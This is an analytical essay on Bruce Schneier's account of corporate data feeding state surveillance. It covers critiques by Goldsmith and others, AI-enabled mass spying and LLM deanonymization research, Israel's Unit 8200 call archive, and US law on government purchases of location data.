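# Bruce Schneier on the public-private surveillance partnership and what AI adds to it

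## Schneier's argument that corporate data collection feeds state surveillance

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer who writes about computer security and wrote *Data and Goliath* (2015). Talbot reported in *Bruce Schneier: NSA Spying Is Making Us Less Safe* that in 2013 Schneier was helping the *Guardian* work through documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government.

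Between 2013 and 2015, Schneier developed the argument that corporate and government surveillance support each other. Companies collect personal data for profit and governments draw on that data, so each has a reason to protect the other's collection. He calls this the public-private surveillance partnership. Since 2023 he has added that artificial intelligence can do the listening and reading that people used to have to do to spy on conversations.

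The American Civil Liberties Union made this argument before Schneier did, in a 2004 report on the "surveillance-industrial complex" that he cites in the *Endnotes* to his book. Schneier was making it by March 2013, when he wrote in CNN's *The Internet is a surveillance state* (2013) that governments use the data corporations collect and corporations buy data from governments. That May, a month before the first Snowden stories, he posted *The Public/Private Surveillance Partnership*, which described the FBI demanding corporate data, agencies buying it, and companies giving it away to stay on good terms with the government. Snowden's leak later supplied documents and a sense of the scale of the surveillance.

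### Why personal data came to pay for free services

Schneier's argument starts from the fact that computers record what they do, whether or not anyone means harm. *How We Sold Our Souls—and More—to the Internet Giants* (2015) describes how Schneier came to think of his refrigerator as a computer that keeps food cold, after a repairman fixed it by replacing its computer. Cars, ovens and cameras had become computers too. A mobile phone cannot ring unless the network can roughly locate it, so the phone company has a record of where the phone's owner works, sleeps and worships, and of which other phones were close by. Schneier's *Your Life, Your Data* (2015), the introduction to the book, mentions researchers who in 2012 used such records to predict where people would be a day later, to within 20 metres.

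Records like these are metadata, which is data about a communication (who contacted whom, when and from where) rather than what anyone said. When officials answered the Snowden stories by saying that the NSA collected "only" metadata, Schneier thought the word "only" was badly misplaced. A private detective told to follow someone would produce much the same list of places and contacts, and an agency mapping a terrorist network may care more about who talks to whom than about what they say. Metadata is also far easier to store and search. *Surveillance is the Business Model of the Internet*, a news report of a talk he gave in Boston in April 2014, includes his example that tailing one car might once have taken five people, whereas agents with the right technology can follow 3,000 cars without extra staff. They then have no need to pick a suspect first and can collect such records on everybody,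 which is mass surveillance.

Schneier says companies built a business on personal data because people like things that are free and convenient. Advertising paid for websites that charged nothing, and advertisers pay more to reach a well-chosen audience, so every site had a reason to learn more about its visitors. He doubts that users ever weighed what they were giving up. His endnotes cite an experiment by Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, who cut the prices of two chocolates by one cent each and found that buyers shifted towards the one that had become free. Companies also keep privacy out of view, so someone logging on to Facebook is thinking about friends. One reporter counted 105 companies tracking him over 36 hours, most of which few people would have heard of. There were also data brokers, companies that gather personal data from many sources and sell it. The World Privacy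 Forum, an advocacy group, estimated in 2013 that there were about 4,000 of them.

This is the reasoning behind Schneier's slogan, "surveillance is the business model of the Internet". He published it twice in November 2013, before the Boston talk to which people often date it. *A Fraying of the Public/Private Surveillance Partnership* (2013) includes it as an aside, followed by "after all", as though readers already knew it, and *"Stalker Economy" Here to Stay* (2013) repeats it twelve days later. He means it fairly literally. He uses "surveillance" in the US military's sense of "systematic observation", and companies observe users in exchange for a service and sell advertisers the chance to reach them. He does not mean that every company does this. His endnotes call Apple something of an exception, but add that apps people pay for may spy on them too.

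Schneier is less careful with the figures. In his "stalker economy" essay, he treats Google's quarterly profit of nearly $3 billion as the difference between what its users' privacy is worth and what its services cost. But that profit is what advertisers paid Google minus its costs. The price users would have asked for their data is a separate figure, and it is unknown.

### How the data passes between companies and the state

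In *Your Life, Under Constant Surveillance* (2013), Schneier argues that companies and governments arrived at mass surveillance from different starting points. Companies had always collected a little data about everyone and began to collect more, while governments had always collected as much as they could about a few people and began to do the same for many. By his account, once corporate files were detailed enough, government agencies had little reason to compile their own. The sixth chapter of *Data and Goliath*, excerpted as *(Big) Brothers-in-arms*, describes how agencies get copies of corporate data.

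The simplest way for a government to get corporate data is to order a company to hand it over. Under a program called PRISM, the NSA legally compelled Microsoft, Google, Apple, Yahoo and others to provide data on people of interest, who Schneier says numbered several thousand. By that description, PRISM was targeted, while the NSA's bulk collection took place on the main lines that carry Internet traffic.

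Governments also pay companies for bulk access to communications, as the British agency GCHQ did with telephone companies such as BT and Vodafone under TEMPORA. Vodafone gave governments direct access to its traffic in Albania, Egypt, Hungary, Ireland and Qatar, and possibly in 29 countries altogether. Schneier could not say how many of these governments paid and how many simply demanded access.

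An agency can shop where marketers shop, too. After the attacks of September 2001 the US government bought a database of Mexico's 65 million registered voters from the data broker ChoicePoint. Schneier's other example is shakier. He has the government buying airline passenger records from a firm called Torch Concepts, but the newspaper story that Schneier cites for it concerns a "release" of data from the airline JetBlue, not a sale. (Such purchases have since become a legal dispute of their own in the United States.)

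Governments can require companies to keep records they might otherwise delete. About a dozen countries had laws requiring Internet providers to keep customer data for some months in case the government wanted it, although the EU's top court struck down the European version in 2014. Agencies also sometimes break into company networks. In a program called MUSCULAR, the NSA eavesdropped on the lines connecting Google's data centers and those connecting Yahoo's, without either company's knowledge.

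"Partnership" is an odd word for that last case. Schneier grants that there is no formal agreement, only "an alliance of interests", and that companies may cooperate, obey a court, or get hacked. The word fits TEMPORA and ChoicePoint well, PRISM less well and MUSCULAR hardly at all. In all these cases, though, a company was handling the data for its own purposes before the state sought it. The claim that state surveillance depends on corporate data handling is weaker than the claim that the two are allied, and much harder to dispute.

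Governments also supply data to companies. Illinois, Ohio, Texas and Florida sold driver's license records to private buyers, and Illinois had made $64.3 million from this by 2008, according to a newspaper report in the endnotes. Some states sold voter registrations. The British government proposed selling taxpayers' data in 2014 and stopped, at least for a time, after a public outcry. Schneier sees a loop in which companies press the government to collect more data, press for its release under open-government laws, then repackage it and sell it back to the government. Others have called this "data laundering". Schneier documents the sales better than the loop, and gives no example that includes every step.

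### Two kinds of law, and how each side gets around its own

In *The Public-Private Surveillance Partnership*, which Bloomberg published in July 2013, Schneier discusses why such an arrangement can be expected to last. He writes that in the United States, constitutional law limits the government, which often needs a court order to search or eavesdrop, while regulatory law limits companies. Historically the two bodies of law had little to do with each other, and neither deals well with a government that gets its information from companies.

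Courts would immediately strike down a law requiring every citizen to carry a tracking device. But people choose to carry phones, and phone companies keep records of their location because they need them and no regulation forbids it. Government agencies then get from the companies location data that they could never have ordered citizens to provide. The Supreme Court made this easier in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), when it held that people have no constitutional claim to privacy in the numbers they dial, because they share those numbers with the phone company.

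Companies also benefit in return. They want to keep using the data as they please, and the government is best placed to stop them. But an agency that relies on corporate data loses information under any law that reduces what companies hold, so the government has an incentive to oppose rules that would protect people from companies. Schneier doesn't think competition will protect people either, because giving customers a choice would cut into profits. The same companies also help fund the politicians who would have to act.

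Schneier gives stronger evidence that the state uses corporate data than that the government holds back regulation to protect its supply. For the first claim, he has court orders, payments and program names. For the second, the July essay identifies an incentive but no case of an agency sinking a privacy bill for that reason. The closest example is in his May essay, which describes CISPA, a bill then before Congress. It would have written the exchange he has in mind into law by letting the government collect personal data from companies without oversight and protecting the companies from lawsuits for handing it over. However, the Obama administration proposed a consumer privacy bill in February 2015, so at least part of a government that depended on the data was willing to restrict it. Congress never passed that bill, as Schneier's theory would predict, but ordinary industry lobbying could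 also explain the outcome.

If governments and companies can each get around their own limits through the other, tightening the limits on only one will not work, so *Data and Goliath* proposes remedies for both. Schneier wants governments to end bulk surveillance and operate with more oversight and less secrecy. According to Murdoch's (2015) review of the book, he would split the NSA into one agency for targeted espionage and another for making networks secure. He wants companies to pay for the harm when they lose people's data, and to keep only the data they need. A phone network has to locate a phone to connect a call, but it does not need to store that location afterwards unless a judge has issued a warrant for that customer. Schneier also proposes "information fiduciaries", firms with a legal duty to the people whose data they hold, somewhat like a doctor's duty to a patient.

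### Whether the companies changed sides after Snowden

By late 2013, Schneier and others were saying that the partnership seemed to be breaking up. In the "fraying" essay, he reasoned that cooperation had not hurt companies while it stayed secret, but that they were now losing customers over it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $35 billion over three years. Yahoo announced that it would encrypt its users' connections by default, and Google moved to encrypt the lines between its data centers. Lavabit, a small e-mail provider, closed down rather than hand over the keys that would have exposed all its customers.

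Four months later, in *Don't Listen to Google and Facebook* (2014), Schneier warned readers not to be taken in. Google now encrypted messages on their way to Google and between its buildings, which shut out anyone tapping a cable. But Google could still read the messages on its own servers, and the government could order it to produce anything it could read. Google could have let only the user hold the key. Schneier gives two reasons why it had not: it wanted the data for itself, and the government would not have allowed it. For the second he cites Lavabit, and also Skype, which Microsoft altered under some form of government persuasion to make eavesdropping easier. He admits he did not know what pressure the government had put on Google.

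This is convincing about encryption but not about the companies' motives. Schneier writes that their quarrels with the government are "mostly role-playing", yet in the same essay he reports that Google and Yahoo knew nothing of MUSCULAR, that technology firms were losing billions in sales, and that the largest of them had publicly supported changing the law. His endnotes cite a *Washington Post* story from later in 2014 reporting that the government had threatened Yahoo with a massive fine to make it release data, which looks like coercion. He was also too pessimistic about what the government would permit. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, finished turning on end-to-end encryption in 2016, so that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. However, WhatsApp can still see who is writing to whom, and Schneier had said that agencies valued such metadata most.

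### Goldsmith's case that people prefer the bargain

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had commented on a draft of the book and was teaching a class with Schneier, is a more awkward critic. Goldsmith (2015), in *The Ends of Privacy*, finds the picture of an out-of-control government exaggerated, but he accepts that the government gets most of its data from firms, and that firms get most of theirs from individuals who give it away. He disputes that this exchange between consumers and firms needs a remedy. Consumers love what they receive, he writes, and are willing to give information in return. As evidence he points to the more than a million apps on each of the two big phone platforms, most of them built on that exchange, and to the small market shares of search engines and e-mail services that respect privacy. He can also cite Schneier's concession in the book that most people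 do not want the changes Schneier proposes.

Schneier addresses this in the book itself, so he was not responding to the review. He says people accept these bargains "without really understanding the terms", and that refusing them is impractical for anyone who needs to study, find a job or keep up with friends. People who switch providers are still watched, but by a different company.

Market shares cannot settle this, because a private search engine would stay small whether people did not care about privacy or had never heard of the engine. Schneier's endnotes mention that 0.06% of users opted out of tracking by an advertising firm called NebuAd, but the firm had put the opt-out link inside a 5,000-word privacy policy, so such figures may reveal little. Still, Goldsmith has a point that Schneier does not fully answer. By 2015 the Snowden stories had been running for nearly two years, the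 trade was no longer much of a secret, and people had kept their phones and accounts. Ignorance explains less of that than it would have in 2012. Schneier's better argument is that people lack alternatives, though he concedes in a note that they do have a choice, if a hard one. He has no Facebook account himself and says that this affects his social life.

Goldsmith's objection to regulation is stronger. Schneier wants Internet companies to be heavily regulated, and Goldsmith finds no convincing explanation of why this would not damage innovation or make the products worse. Schneier replies that privacy is worth protecting because it is moral, whether or not it is efficient. That is a reason to accept some harm to innovation and products, but it does not show how large the harm would be. Goldsmith also asks why a government that Schneier distrusts would regulate wisely, or could be trusted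 with the extra data that regulators would need. Rules that make companies delete data they do not need partly avoid this problem, since they leave less data for anybody to misuse. The rest of the objection is a real difficulty, and Schneier's own theory makes it worse, because he asks the state to restrict collection while arguing that it has a reason not to. In the July 2013 essay, he says that voters would have to force the change on both the state and the companies, and that this will not be easy.

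Goldsmith's last argument is historical. He opens with a 1970 *Newsweek* article, "The Assault on Privacy", which warned that the United States had become "one of the snoopiest and most data-conscious nations" in history and that huge computers were swapping mountains of personal data. It also quotes the law professor Charles Fried saying that people adjust their behavior and their ideas of privacy to new demands for information. Goldsmith suggests that people adjusted then and will do so again.

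But a warning isn't false just because it came early, and the costs of surveillance have changed since 1970 as Schneier's example of the 3,000 cars is meant to show. Americans also did more than adjust. In 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act, which restricts the files that federal agencies keep on people but hardly applies to those kept by private companies.

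## Why Schneier says AI makes mass spying possible, and whether it does

The corporate records that Schneier wrote about up to 2015 mostly show where people went and whom they contacted. Their conversations were harder to collect and much harder to use. In a December 2023 *Slate* essay, *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, he argued that AI would change this. About two years later he republished the essay in a law journal as *AI and Spying*, with footnotes and few other changes.

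Both versions open with a private detective. A detective hired to spy on someone bugs their house or taps their phone and reports their conversations, while one hired for surveillance reports where they went, whom they contacted and what they bought. Schneier uses "surveillance" here only for records of this second kind, a narrower meaning than the "systematic observation" of his earlier work. "Spying" is learning what people say or write, and mass spying is doing it to very many people at once.

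### Why listening stayed expensive

Phones and other computers had taken over the work of following people. American law also made phones easier for the police to tap, and governments could buy spyware from firms such as NSO Group, but somebody still had to listen to the recordings and work out what mattered. China's government could censor posts containing particular words, but Schneier calls this method coarse and easy to bypass.

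He thinks large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, remove this limit because they can summarize and sort. An LLM can turn an hour-long meeting into a page, or group millions of conversations by topic and list who is talking about what. Schneier admits that LLMs miss important things and get others wrong, but he says that people do too, and that nobody can copy a trained listener a million times. Most of his argument depends on this comparison, because it means an LLM doesn't have to do better than a person as long as it is good enough and costs very little.

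Because the recordings are kept, they can also be searched later. With stored location data, an investigator can already look for every pair of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, which may indicate a secret meeting. This works even if nobody suspected the owners at the time. Schneier expects stored conversations to become searchable in the same way. In his examples, an official could ask who has discussed a certain topic in the past month, who is planning to attend a political protest, or, once person A has done something, whether anyone told A to do it.

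The sources in Schneier's law-journal footnotes are weaker than his argument. For the claim about sorting millions of conversations, he cites a 2021 paper on summarizing chat logs and a Google page promoting its customers' uses of AI. For the one-page summary of a meeting, he cites an advertisement by Otter, a transcription company. These sources show that such products exist, but not how well they would work on muffled phone calls between people trying not to be understood.

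AI also supplies only part of what mass spying needs, because someone has to record the conversations and keep them. Schneier points out that Siri and Alexa are always listening and that "the conversations just aren't being saved yet". He is predicting that they will be saved, and that advertisers will want conversations mined. End-to-end encryption also keeps the content of many messages from anyone who taps the line.

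### What it costs to unmask a pseudonym

The claim about cost is easier to test. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI the task of working out who is behind a pseudonymous account from that person's posts, which used to take a patient investigator. The task requires reading a great deal of what people say and drawing a conclusion about each of them, although it isn't eavesdropping.

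Their main subjects were users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. Because the researchers knew who these people were, they could remove the names, links and handles and test whether AI could identify them. An AI agent with web search correctly named 226 of 338 users (67% recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (90% precision). Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

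In a separate experiment, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. An LLM extracted revealing details from each person's posts, a search produced a shortlist of candidates, and an LLM selected a match or none. Across the paper's experiments, such methods reached up to 68% recall at 90% precision, while the best method without an LLM stayed close to zero. Against the full pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the figures were 55% with an LLM and 0.1% without.

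People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't hiding, however, and Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured is probably too high for people who are. One test did involve concealment, because the AI company Anthropic had removed some identifying details from its interviews with 125 scientists before publishing them. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and, as far as the researchers could tell from checking by hand, named nine correctly and two wrongly.

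Recall also depended heavily on how much a person had said. The researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film comments into two artificial accounts, then tried to match the pairs. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A complete record of someone's phone calls reveals much more about them than comments on ten films.

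The paper supports Schneier on cost. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours. They did not time anyone, but a few dollars would buy very little of an investigator's day. The models they used date from late 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Schneier himself made the best technical objection to this in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (2006), long before LLMs. He imagined a system that sifts a trillion calls, e-mails, purchases and other events a year for signs of ten terrorist plots. He generously assumed that it would wrongly flag only one innocent event in 100 and miss only one real plot in 1,000. It would still raise a billion false alarms, or false positives, for every plot it found, and the police would have 27 million of them to investigate each day. When the thing sought is rare enough,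 false positives far outnumber real cases even if the test is very good.

He contrasted this with credit-card fraud, where data mining works. Thieves use about 1% of American cards each year, many of them buy the same sorts of goods, and the bank only has to make one phone call after a false alarm. Terrorist plots are extremely rare and have no well-defined profile, and each false alarm sends investigators after an innocent person.

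The numbers look better if the system judges people rather than single events, as an LLM reading all of someone's messages might. Suppose it reads the messages of 300 million people, including 3,000 plotters a government wants to find, and correctly classifies 99% of the plotters and 99% of everyone else. It flags 2,970 plotters, but also about 3 million other people, so only about 0.1% of the people it flags are plotters. At four hours a file, investigators would need about 12 million hours to check them all, or a year's work for some 6,000 people.

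Whether that makes the system useless depends on how much work it takes to check the people it flags. In July 2006 Schneier posted *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, which quotes a similar calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university. Rudmin found that about 1.3% of the people flagged would be terrorists and concluded that the surveillance was useless. A reader commented that looking at 100 people to find one terrorist seemed "rather useful". That objection is reasonable, and it is stronger now that LLMs can do some of the checking.

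If an AI review of each flagged file costs $1 to $4, as Lermen and colleagues paid for a different task, reviewing 3 million files costs $3 million to $12 million. If the reviewer is also right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the first system's, about 2,940 plotters and 30,000 innocent people remain flagged. Precision rises to 9%, and about 66 investigators could check the remaining files in a year.

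But the two systems probably would not err independently. They read the same messages, and the innocent people whom the first system flagged are those whose messages look suspicious, such as a crime novelist, a reporter who covers extremists or a teenager who makes violent jokes. A second model, probably trained on much the same text, is likely to misjudge many of the same people. If it repeated every mistake, precision would stay at 0.1%. If the errors were fully independent, a third review would raise precision to 91%, which is implausibly high for catching terrorists. The cost estimate also leaves out the first reading, which would add $300 million to $1.2 billion at the same $1 to $4 a person.

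A system can also decline to answer unless it is very sure. For one of their Reddit experiments, Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of the matches with 90% precision. To do that, it would have to give a wrong match for only about one in a million of the accounts that have none. They had 5,000 such accounts to test it on, far too few to establish an error rate that low.

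The objection is strongest against a search for plotters. It is weaker against Schneier's protest query because protesters aren't rare. If 3 million of the 300 million people are planning to attend a demonstration, the same 99% test flags 2.97 million of them and 2.97 million others, so half of its flags are correct after a single pass. Schneier's 2006 writing about terrorists is therefore compatible with his writing about politics since 2023. In July 2006 he had already quoted a text that described such surveillance as useful for monitoring political opposition.

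### When errors do not matter to the government

In 2025 Schneier went further and argued that false positives are no drawback for some governments. *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, which he wrote for *Lawfare*, describes mistakes as "a feature and not a bug" of authoritarian surveillance. His example is ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. If ICE sometimes arrests citizens and deports innocent people, everyone has to be afraid, including people who would know they were safe if it went after only those it could lawfully arrest.

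A system that is useless for finding plotters can still frighten people into obeying. The one in the worked example flags 99% of plotters and 1% of everybody else. Nearly everyone it flags is innocent, but avoiding whatever it looks for still greatly reduces a person's risk. This suggests that people would have a reason to behave, which they wouldn't if arrests were random. Schneier also writes that the mistakes are "by design", but gives no evidence for this. His argument doesn't depend on it, because people will fear wrongful arrest whether or not anyone planned it.

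The same essay is hard to reconcile with his predictions about AI. Schneier reassures readers that a government can single out only a limited number of people, then asks them to imagine an official assigned to each apartment building, for whom it would be worth reading all the residents' e-mail and chat logs. In *AI and Spying*, he had already given that work to a machine. But hacking a phone or raiding a home also takes effort, and an LLM that can read messages does not remove it.

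### What intelligence agencies are known to do

Schneier's essays on mass spying are forecasts, and he doesn't claim inside knowledge of any agency's AI. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, pieces together what it can from leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements. It says only that agencies "appear to" use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the tools can "likely" analyze sentiment, map relationships and identify targets. The firmest evidence comes from the agencies themselves. In 2024 the then heads of the CIA and its British counterpart MI6 said they were using AI to summarize and to pick out key information in a mass of data. Schneier describes the same technique, but the two chiefs didn't say whose data it was.

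Brendan Horsley, who oversees New Zealand's two intelligence agencies and had inside access to them, reports in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (2026) that both have been cautious with AI. They use it to sort large or unstructured collections of data for people to analyze, and neither relies on its output for decisions. His public summary leaves out the technical details.

Neither account shows an agency searching the conversations of a whole population. The closest documented case is Israel's surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, who number about 5.3 million by the figures in Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud*. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (2025), a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence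 sources. The servers of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's rough equivalent of the NSA, had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people the unit regarded as suspects. In 2022 the unit began storing the calls of millions on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Listening to that much audio would take 100,000 people a year of full-time work, so Schneier is right that human labor limits spying. But the unit had also run out of storage, which his essays treat as a solved problem. The public-private partnership takes a new form here, because the state intercepted the calls itself and rented storage from a company.

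The investigation also includes an example of searching backwards in time. An officer who had served in the West Bank told +972 Magazine that when the army wants to arrest someone but lacks a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Other sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft at first said that it knew of no surveillance of civilians on its services, and the army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. In September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some of those services in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The company did not look at the stored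 data, out of respect for its customer's privacy, so it did not confirm what the data contained. An outside law firm's review reached the same findings in June 2026, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

How the army analyzes the calls is less certain, because the evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reports that Unit 8200 already used smaller language models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and pick out people who expressed anger at the occupation. Commanders who knew no Arabic could then choose suspects themselves, and intelligence sources said arrests had become much more frequent as a result. These sources were more concerned about the number of arrests than about the models' accuracy. One said that a commander sometimes "wants 100 arrests per month".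 The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune, separately found that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance.

The unit was also building its own LLM, trained on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Officers would be able to ask it questions about particular people, much as Schneier imagines. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine, which published its report in March 2025, could not establish whether the army had started to use it.

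## Whether governments should be free to buy and search what companies collect

Unit 8200 intercepted Palestinians' calls itself, but Schneier and Cohn (2026) write in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* that American agencies get most of their mass surveillance data from private companies. Cindy Cohn is a lawyer who long worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Schneier and Cohn's examples include sheriffs and ICE agents who use phone location data and license-plate cameras run by private firms. Officials now admit to some of this, and the dispute is over whether it should be lawful.

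### What the FBI admits to buying

At a Senate hearing on March 18, 2026, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel did not make that commitment. He said the FBI buys "commercially available information", the government's term for data that anyone can buy, and that the information had led to "some valuable intelligence". FedScoop reported the exchange in *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026).

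The Washington Times (2026) called this a reversal, because Patel's predecessor, Christopher Wray, had told the same committee in 2023 that to his knowledge the FBI did not buy Americans' location data. Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, writes that Wray also said the bureau had once used such data in a national security pilot and had no further plans for it.

But Patel's answer was vaguer than the headlines. Commercially available information includes much besides location data, and an FBI spokesperson told FedScoop that Patel "did not state the FBI is purchasing Americans' location data". The bureau, which previously denied buying location data, now declines to say whether it does.

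Other agencies have bought such data for years. According to *End-Running Warrants*, an article in a Yale law journal, the Department of Homeland Security has spent millions of dollars since 2017 on phone location data from two brokers, Venntel and Babel Street. Venntel's parent company claims to have data on more than 150 million devices.

### From a weather app to a police map

When someone opens an app or page with ads, companies bid for the space within milliseconds. To help them decide how much to bid, the phone sends its internet address, its type and, if it has GPS, its latitude and longitude, according to Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data*. A bidder that loses the auction still sees the data and can keep it, so brokers as well as advertisers can get data from the auctions.

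Penlink, a company that sells software to the police, turns location data from phone apps into a searchable map called Webloc. *Another Way Police Are Locating People from Their Smartphones* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's report on the company's documents. Webloc draws on weather, gaming, e-mail and religious apps. Its data goes back 12 months and can update hourly. An officer can choose a place and a time and see which phones in the data were there.

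Location data of this kind often comes with an advertising ID rather than a name or phone number. ICE has argued that this removes any constitutional problem. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, call that argument spurious, because buyers can work out whose ID it is. Few people could be the owner of a phone that is at one particular house every night and one particular office every weekday.

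Webloc fits Schneier's 2013 account well, because the police get a map that no official could have ordered people to supply. "Partnership" describes this arrangement better than it described PRISM, because the companies sell willingly. Nobody outside government knows how large the trade is. The head of a privacy software firm told FedScoop that there is no central federal record of what agencies buy or how much they spend.

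### What the Supreme Court has left open

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The ruling made an exception to the rule from *Smith v. Maryland* that people lose their claim to privacy in what they share with a company. The police in *Carpenter* had compelled a phone company to produce its records, and the Court did not consider data that a broker offers for sale.

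The Court extended *Carpenter* on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to make Google search for phones within 150 meters of it. Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's, along with about two hours of his movements. The government argued that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location history. The Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The majority reasoned that people carry smartphones to use what is on them, so they do not give up their constitutional rights by accepting an app's terms, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

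Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the ruling would change little, because Google now leaves location history on users' own phones and has none to hand over. Police had used warrants for this data thousands of times a year, and Google ended the practice when it stopped holding the data. That is good evidence for one of Schneier's remedies, which is for companies to hold less data. But it fits poorly with his theory that companies and the state protect each other's surveillance, because no law forced Google to make the change.

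Courts still have not squarely decided whether buying location data is the same as compelling a company to produce it, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*. The best legal argument for the buyers is in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment*, where Kerr (2021) argues that the government can buy even records that *Carpenter* protects. His argument does not need the old rule about shared data. He reasons that a company has authority over its own business records, so it can consent to a search by selling them even if its users object, much as one housemate can let the police into a shared kitchen.

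Tokson (2023) argues in *When the Government Buys Sensitive Personal Data* that such purchases probably violate the Fourth Amendment. Jake Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, and Ringrose argue that after *Chatrie* it makes little sense for the data's protection to depend on whether the government paid. This is a good answer to the claim that the data has no protection, but Kerr's point is about who can consent. Laperruque comes closer to answering that point when he compares the purchases to agents paying a landlord for the key to an apartment, since a landlord generally cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home.

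Much depends on whether a company holding someone's location data is more like a housemate, who can consent to a police search of shared space, or a landlord, who generally can't consent to a search of a tenant's home. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* supports the landlord comparison, because he would treat the data as the user's own papers, which Google held for the user. The majority relied on expectations of privacy instead, and the government can still make Kerr's argument.

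### Why anyone may buy it but perhaps not the police

Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the intelligence committee, says he hopes the FBI is buying the data if anyone else can buy it and it helps the FBI find "a depraved child molester or savage cartel leader". He compares the data to trash left on the curb, which the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that police could search. It seems odd to let a marketing firm use the data to sell shoes but not let the FBI use it to find a murderer.

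The Biden administration made a similar argument in April 2024 against the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned many such purchases. It objected that the bill would restrict American agencies while leaving companies and foreign adversaries free to buy the same data. The House passed the bill anyway, and it stalled in the Senate. The administration's opposition is an example, which Schneier's 2013 essays lacked, of a government opposing a privacy bill to keep its supply of data. But the bill would have limited only what agencies could buy and left companies free to collect. President Biden also ordered limits that year on selling Americans' bulk personal data to adversary countries, as Uren notes, so his administration was willing to shrink the market a little.

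The comparison with trash is weak, because people know when they are throwing something away, but few know that a prayer app may sell their location. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a better answer to Cotton. He told FedScoop that a car rental company "can't send armed federal agents to bust down your door", which is a reason to treat the same data differently depending on who holds it. Uren would also distinguish between agencies. He thinks foreign intelligence agencies could buy data under written policies and strong oversight, but the FBI should need a warrant because it has coercive powers over Americans.

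Wyden wants a warrant rule as well, and says purchases are "particularly dangerous" now that AI can comb through so much private information. In March 2026 he and others introduced a new version of the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying Americans' data without a warrant. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the 2023 version with him and also sees the purchases as a way around the warrant requirement.

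Requiring a warrant would often do little to hinder the FBI in the cases Cotton describes, because agents looking for a known cartel leader can probably show a judge good reason to search. The requirement would far more strongly limit the searches Webloc is built for, in which investigators look at everyone who was in a place before they have a suspect. After *Chatrie*, it is unclear when even a warrant could authorize such a search.

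### Section 702 and searches for Americans

The reform bill would also change Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government compels companies to hand over data rather than buying it. Since 2008, it has let intelligence agencies collect the calls and messages of chosen foreigners abroad from American companies. PRISM operated under it. A special court approves the rules once a year, so agencies do not need a court order for each target. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published by the news site anoni.net. The agencies also get the messages of Americans who were in touch with a target, and the FBI can search these for a particular American without a warrant.

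Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, blames congressional leaders for blocking votes on reforms. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, also says Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

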